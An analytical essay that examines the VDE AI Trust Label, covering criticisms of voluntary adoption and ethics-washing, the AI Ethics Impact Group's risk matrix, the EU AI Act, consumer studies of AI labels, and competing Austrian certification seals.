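The 2022 specification repeats the claim that VCIO explains how to deal with value conflicts, but it does not include the ranking methods. Question F1.7 comes closest, covering trade-offs between fairness and objectives such as performance or privacy. The grade depends on how well the developer documented the trade-off and how far the affected groups took part, not on whether fairness took priority. The specification has no equivalent question for a conflict such as one between privacy and reliability.

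Yurrita and colleagues show tensions between values by arranging them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as privacy and security, share a motivation, while privacy and explainability are on opposite sides because they tend to conflict. The VDE's label gives five separate letter grades without showing how they relate. A buyer who sees an A for privacy and a D for transparency cannot tell whether the company gave up some transparency to protect people's data or just kept poor records.

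## Disputes over voluntary use and ethics-washing

No law requires companies to use the AI Trust Label, and VDE SPEC 90012 sets no minimum grades. Corrêa and colleagues object that companies, users or public authorities can therefore set whatever minimum they like. They also point out that the grades do not depend on how risky a product is. In their view, the effort to apply principles in practice may become "moot" if nobody objectively measures a product's risks.

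Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and is rated D for fairness. The company could require at least a D for all its products, then truthfully announce that the software meets its ethical standard. The specification does not prohibit a D for hiring software.

Corrêa and colleagues' own framework, ethical problem-solving, ties its recommendations to risk. Evaluators answer surveys about an application's possible effects, a matrix converts the answers into an impact level, and each level has its own recommendations. Corrêa and colleagues describe the framework as "not self-imposing". Adoption is voluntary, so a company that dislikes the recommendations can presumably disregard them unless a law or a customer requires it to follow them.

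### The risk matrix

The AI Ethics Impact Group had addressed this objection in 2020, but Corrêa and colleagues do not discuss its answer in their review. The group wanted the label to describe a product and left it to regulators and users to judge what is acceptable. It thought writing requirements for every use of AI would be as unworkable as a criminal code that set a sentence for every conceivable case. Regulators would instead use a risk matrix to sort uses into five classes, then set minimum grades for each class.

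Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig, of the Kaiserslautern laboratory in the consortium, devised the matrix in 2019 in a proposal for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv). The letter grades came later, so the federation's link to the matrix does not mean that it endorsed them.

The horizontal axis of the matrix is the intensity of potential harm. It covers effects on fundamental rights and social justice, the number of people affected, and effects on society as a whole. The group rejected the usual formula of damage multiplied by probability because it could equate a very likely small harm, such as getting caught in a storm without an umbrella, with a very unlikely nuclear accident.

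The vertical axis measures how much people depend on the decision. They depend on it less if a human decides whether to act on the system's output, if they can switch to another system or avoid such systems, and if they can challenge a wrong decision in time. The same recommendation algorithm would therefore rank low on both axes when it selects clothing advertisements and high on both when it controls access to medicines.

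| Class | What the group recommended |
|---|---|
| 0 | No rating, but a check afterwards in doubtful cases |
| 1 | An interface for testing the system from outside, and an explanation of its role in the decision |
| 2 | Disclosure of the input data to an audience the regulator chooses, and quality figures that outsiders can verify |
| 3 | Only decisions that humans can understand, with all information open to checks by at least a panel of experts |
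| 4 | No AI at all, for example in autonomous weapons |

The group suggested, for example, that a system in class 2 might need at least a B in all ratings. If regulators put hiring software in class 2 and applied this rule, the company with the D for fairness could not sell its software for that purpose. The group added that the minimums could differ between values and between fields such as medicine and transport.

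The matrix has no numerical boundaries between classes. The group admitted that the boundaries would be somewhat vague and wanted regulators to set them with scientific advice. A minimum of B would be less strict than it sounds because the 2022 specification averages grades. A product with an E and two As on the three fairness criteria would still get a B.

The larger problem with this answer is that it depends on a regulator. The group knew this and urged the European Commission to prepare legislation that would give its framework a status similar to the energy label's. The 2022 specification omits the matrix and leaves others to set minimum grades. Corrêa and colleagues' objection is therefore a strong one against the label that the VDE published, though it is weak against the 2020 proposal as a whole.

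### What the AI Act leaves to voluntary labels

The AI Act also sorts uses of AI by risk, but without letter grades. It bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. For high-risk uses, which include many systems for hiring and credit scoring, it sets requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. Some other systems have transparency duties; a chatbot, for example, generally has to make clear that it is a machine. For the rest, the law encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

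These obligations take effect in stages. In September 2026, European committees were still working on the Act's technical standards, according to *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (APA-OTS, 2026), a press release from the Austrian certification company TRUSTIFAI.

The law now sets requirements for roughly the uses for which the AI Ethics Impact Group most wanted minimum grades. A voluntary label like the VDE's can add the most for lower-risk products, where the law requires less, but the group expected most AI systems to fall into class 0, where it thought no rating was necessary. A label could still show that a high-risk product exceeds the legal requirements, and buyers may care about fairness or privacy in products that the law barely covers.

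There is also a grey area between high-risk systems and others. Baeva, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Welche Zertifizierung ist hilfreich für Verbraucher*innen?*, a German white paper on which AI certificates help consumers, gave the example of a smartwatch. In normal use, the watch did not count as high-risk under the draft AI Act, but it would if someone used it to record and analyse data for a medical diagnosis. Baeva and colleagues supported voluntary certificates outside the high-risk category, partly because people also want low-risk systems to be reliable and safe.

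### A distinction or a sales trick

Accusations of ethics-washing in European AI policy predate the VDE's specification. In *Vertrauenswürdige KI Made in Germany und Europe*, Krokowski and Hirsch-Kreinsen (2022) of the Technical University of Dortmund examined whether "trustworthy AI" from Germany and Europe was a real distinction or a sales trick. They reviewed policy documents and drew on 16 interviews with AI experts from business and research.

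They found that the idea was not unique to Europe, since Canada, India, Australia, Brazil and China had all published strategies or guidelines with similar ethical aims. One of the scientists they interviewed called trustworthy AI an artificial distinction and feared that certification would become a business model in its own right. They also quoted the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a former member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, who had dismissed trustworthy AI as a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers.

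Krokowski and Hirsch-Kreinsen thought the accusation had some substance in Germany, because official ambitions did not match what they saw in research policy. A 2022 report of about 190 pages by the government's expert commission on research and innovation never used the words "trustworthy" or "ethical" in connection with AI. But the two also considered it legitimate and sensible to take account of ethical guidelines.

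The study criticized a political slogan and cited the AI Ethics Impact Group only on the obstacles to putting AI ethics into practice. The VDE's label is more specific than a slogan, since anyone can read its 53 questions and dispute a company's answers. The study therefore gives reason to be suspicious of the word "trust" in marketing, but it is not evidence against the label.

### How a label could serve ethics-washing

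A company could most easily misuse the label by grading its own product too generously. Many of the answers depend on judgement, such as whether a data set's documentation is complete. Baeva and colleagues warn that self-assessment can lead to low thresholds, selective criteria, inadequate tests and patchy monitoring. The VDE's fixed questions make it harder for a company to select criteria, but it can still resolve doubtful answers in its own favour.

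In footnote 11 of its report, the AI Ethics Impact Group left open whether a manufacturer's own claim was enough or an independent assessment was necessary. Its "initial hypothesis" was that grades A to D should require an independent assessment, while manufacturers could declare grades E to G themselves. This makes sense because few companies would falsely claim a low grade.

The VDE's later plan was looser because it let companies choose between grading themselves and paying for an audit. If that choice applies to every grade, a company could award itself an A. A buyer would then need to know whether anyone else had checked the grade.

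The group's warning about "fig leaf behaviour" applied to schemes that look only at a company's processes, not to labels in general. It also feared that these schemes would move sensitive decisions into internal committees, which are often not transparent. Some of the VDE's questions, such as those on fairness in development, reward good procedures. An outside audit would not solve the problem there, because an honest auditor would confirm the A rating that a company earned for its procedures.

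A company could also use the label selectively, labelling the one product that scores well and leaving the others unlabelled, and every grade it published would still be correct. EU sellers have to show a refrigerator's energy grade even when it is poor, whereas a company whose product gets a D for privacy can leave the AI Trust Label off.

Buyers could counter this by assuming the worst about any product without a label, but only if they know the label and expect to see it. Companies with middling grades would then have a reason to publish them, and only the worst products would stay unlabelled. As long as hardly any products carry the label, buyers can't infer anything about a product from its absence.

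Experience with other voluntary labels is discouraging. Baeva and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gossen and colleagues of sustainability labels for fashion in German online shops. Only 14% of the products labelled as sustainable had a credible label that a third party had checked. Two thirds had a label that the manufacturer or retailer had defined and awarded. The VDE's scheme would avoid part of this problem, because every company would have to use the same published criteria.

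### How people respond to AI labels

Even an accurate label can mislead if people trust a product for reasons that nobody checked. The first experimental evidence on AI labels came from Switzerland, where Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, a sample representative of the Swiss census (*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, 2023).

The researchers used an existing label from the Swiss Digital Initiative. A service gets the label only if independent auditors find that it meets all 35 criteria, which cover security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Participants considered low-stakes uses of AI (music recommendations, route planning and price comparison) and high-stakes ones (medical diagnosis, hiring and loans). They rated their trust in the AI and their willingness to use it before and after seeing the label.

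Both ratings rose significantly in both kinds of scenario, and they rose more when the stakes were high. This helps people if the label is accurate, but an inaccurate label would mislead them most where mistakes do the most harm. The before-and-after design may exaggerate the effect, since some participants could have guessed what the researchers expected.

The interviewees preferred independent audits and found terms such as "fairness" ambiguous. One wanted the label to add a criterion for how often the AI was right. Another dismissed the label's four categories as beautiful words.

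Later evidence is mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap*, by Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, cites a 2024 study led by Wischnewski that found no such positive effect from AI trust seals. For their own study, presented at a 2025 AI ethics conference, they interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked in technology. Three were AI experts, eight had engineering experience with AI, four were users and one was a beginner.

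Fischer and colleagues showed participants prototype labels for two image-recognition models. Each label had an overall letter grade and separate figures for accuracy, energy use, running time and robustness. The model graded A recognised about 63% of test images correctly, and the model graded C about 81%. The A model ranked higher partly because it used much less energy, so anyone who took the grade as a measure of accuracy would have chosen the less accurate one.

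The interviewees liked how quickly they could read the labels, but some misunderstood them. One thought "robustness" meant that a model rarely hallucinates, although the figure showed how well the models performed on corrupted images. Another wanted to know how much each figure counted towards the overall letter. The VDE's label could cause similar confusion, since "reliability" is just as easy to misread and buyers do not see the averages behind the letters.

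The interviewees had hardly mentioned energy use when they described what they needed from AI, but they discussed it readily once they saw it on a label. The values chosen for a label may therefore influence even buyers who pay little attention to the grades.

The interviewees disagreed about who should award such labels. Many liked the idea of a central, official or independent authority but struggled to name one. Nearly half worried that an authority would be biased. One mentioned bribery, and another thought companies might trick the system, as had happened with organic food labels. Some preferred an open method that anyone could use to check the results. Fischer and colleagues concluded that independent certification is essential but warned that a flexible label could hide trade-offs and aid greenwashing.

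The sample was small and probably favourable to labels. The researchers recruited through their own networks, five participants were former colleagues, and two of the researchers had developed the software that produced the prototypes.

Neither study tested the VDE's label. The Swiss label is a single mark for services that pass every criterion, so the survey cannot show how people would react to a product with an A for privacy and an E for fairness. The prototypes in the interviews did use letters, but to grade technical performance. The VDE's label would plausibly raise trust, but nobody knows by how much, or whether people would trust a self-declared grade less than an audited one.

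### What a voluntary certificate would need

Baeva and colleagues' white paper presents eight theses on how voluntary AI certificates could be useful to consumers. It came out of workshops in early 2023 at a German centre for trustworthy AI. It does not assess the VDE's label, but one of its 12 authors, Michael Puntschuh, had worked on both the 2020 report and the 2022 specification. Several of the white paper's demands go beyond what the VDE had published.

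| What Baeva and colleagues want | The VDE's label |
|---|---|
| Minimum standards for different uses | No minimum grades |
| Independent testers, ideally accredited | A paid audit as an option |
| Consumer groups involved in developing the tests | No consumer organisation in the 2022 project group |
| Separate certification for uses with different risks | The same grades for every use |
| Clear information on criteria and testers | Published criteria; a product database planned |

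By their definition, a self-graded product would not have a certificate at all, because certification means that an impartial third party has checked it.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether a product can be graded apart from its use. Baeva and colleagues argue that even general properties such as robustness are hard to assess this way, for example in large language models, which people can use for many purposes. The AI Ethics Impact Group wanted to account for context after grading, using a risk matrix, but the 2022 specification leaves the matrix out. The MISSION KI quality standard sets its minimum grades by use, although an outside check is optional there too.

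Two rival seals in Austria are marketed as independently checked. TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of the testing company TÜV Austria, a software research centre and the University of Linz, offers a scheme called TRUSTED AI, which tests whether a system is good enough for a defined use. TÜV Austria issues the certificate. In the company's APA-OTS press release, its managing director said that trust in AI comes from verifiable evidence, not self-assessment. The company has an interest in this view because it sells independent checks.

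The research centre Know Center scheduled the launch of its own seal for 8 September 2026. Its invitation, APA-OTS's *Pressekonferenz* (2026), promised independent expert checks and a presentation of the first Austrian project to have passed. More seals give companies more choice but may not help buyers. One of Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees complained that there were already 20 organic food labels and that consumers could hardly tell them apart.
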